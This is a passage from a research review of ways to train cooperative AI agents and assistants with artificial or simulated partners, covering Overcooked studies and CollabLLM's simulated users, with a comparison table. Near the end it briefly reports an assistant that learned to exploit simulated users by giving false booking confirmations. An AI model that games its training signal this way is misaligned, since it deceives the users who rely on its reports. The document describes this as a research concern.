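Programs produced the recordings that the paper calls human data. For the walking and running tasks, Liu and colleagues trained programs on altered rewards and recorded them. For the Atari games, they took recordings of learning programs from a public dataset and sorted them into three styles. They do report a correlation of 0.87 between their rankings and human evaluations, but they don't describe who made the evaluations or how. The experiments therefore show that ten episodes can be enough to change an agent's style, at least when the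 style is as consistent as a program's.

An agent can also forget how to cooperate. If it trains on a few recordings of one person, it may adopt their style but lose its ability to work with anyone else. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI*, which shares two authors with the ALIGN-GAP paper. They assume that people can give a little preference-related feedback in advance but can't play during training. Their method alternates between learning from that feedback and practising online to recover the agent's ability to generalise. In the kitchen, the agent might learn from recordings that its user wants tomato soup, practise with various cooks until it can work with them again, and then return to the recordings.

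Ma and colleagues report strong results in a benchmark based on Overcooked, across several preference styles and cooperative scenarios. The alternation suits a human teammate because it separates the preferences and the practice that a stand-in usually has to provide. Recordings supply the preferences, and artificial partners can supply the practice. But the recordings contain no reactions to the new agent, so they can't show that the user dislikes something the agent has only just learned to do.

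### Language models that play the user

Training for language-model assistants usually rewards one reply at a time, although a user may need several exchanges to get what they want. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second language model to play the user. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as writing a document, and continues the conversation from the assistant's latest reply.

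The program simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply and gives the reply their average score. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and another language model's rating of how good the interaction was. Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe without saying which soup. If the assistant guesses, it is right half the time and scores 1. Otherwise it needs a correction, which lowers the score to 0.6, so guessing averages 0.8. If asking first always leads to the right recipe but lowers the score by 0.1, it scores 0.9. A rater who saw only the first reply might well have preferred a complete recipe to a question.

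In simulated conversations about writing, programming and mathematics, the trained assistant did 18.5% better at the tasks on average than the comparison models, and language-model judges rated it 46.3% more interactive. Wu and colleagues then tested it with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that training an assistant with simulated users can help real users, at least with writing.

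A simulated user can pursue a goal, answer questions and object to a bad draft, but it is less clear how well simulated users capture the differences between people. In an experiment reported in July 2026, participants helped build language-model agents to represent them, and most came to feel that their agents did this well. An independent check found that the agents' answers were much more alike, more decisive and more abstract than those of the human sample, so the participants' confidence was poor evidence that the agents were accurate.

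These differences could affect what an assistant learns. If every simulated user knows exactly what they want, a clarifying question always gets a useful answer, and the assistant may learn to ask too many questions. A real user might reply that they don't know yet. An assistant can also learn to exploit its simulated users, as the one that gave false booking confirmations did. A simulated user that never notices such tricks will reward them.

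### Comparing the stand-ins

| Method | What it needs | What it captures | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings of people doing the task | Typical human moves and mistakes | 114 people: better than practising alone, worse than Fictitious Co-Play |
| Fictitious Co-Play | The task's reward | Different conventions and levels of skill | 114 people: highest scores and most preferred |
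| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | The task's reward and a list of events people may care about | Fixed likes and dislikes | 60 people: most helpful in free play, with higher scores in some kitchens |
| ALIGN-GAP | A trained agent and ten recorded episodes | One style of play, without a teammate | A correlation with human evaluations, but no described study |
| Simulated users | A language model and a goal for each user | Requests, answers and objections in conversation | 201 people: more satisfied and faster |

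The details of training can matter more than the choice of partners, so the two Overcooked studies can't simply be combined to rank hidden preferences above an ordinary pool and an ordinary pool above imitation. In one kitchen, Yu and colleagues' own version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 282.8 with an imitation of people, twice the best result published until then. Adding hidden preferences raised the score only to 300.3. Imitation might also do better with the improved training.

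Neither kind of artificial cook gives the agent feedback on its behaviour. A partner with hidden preferences could, because the weights that determine its actions could also be used to rank two clips. An agent could then practise learning from the comparisons made by a teammate whose goal is something other than the highest score. Such a partner would still be easier to learn from than a person, because its weights never change and it doesn't get tired of answering.
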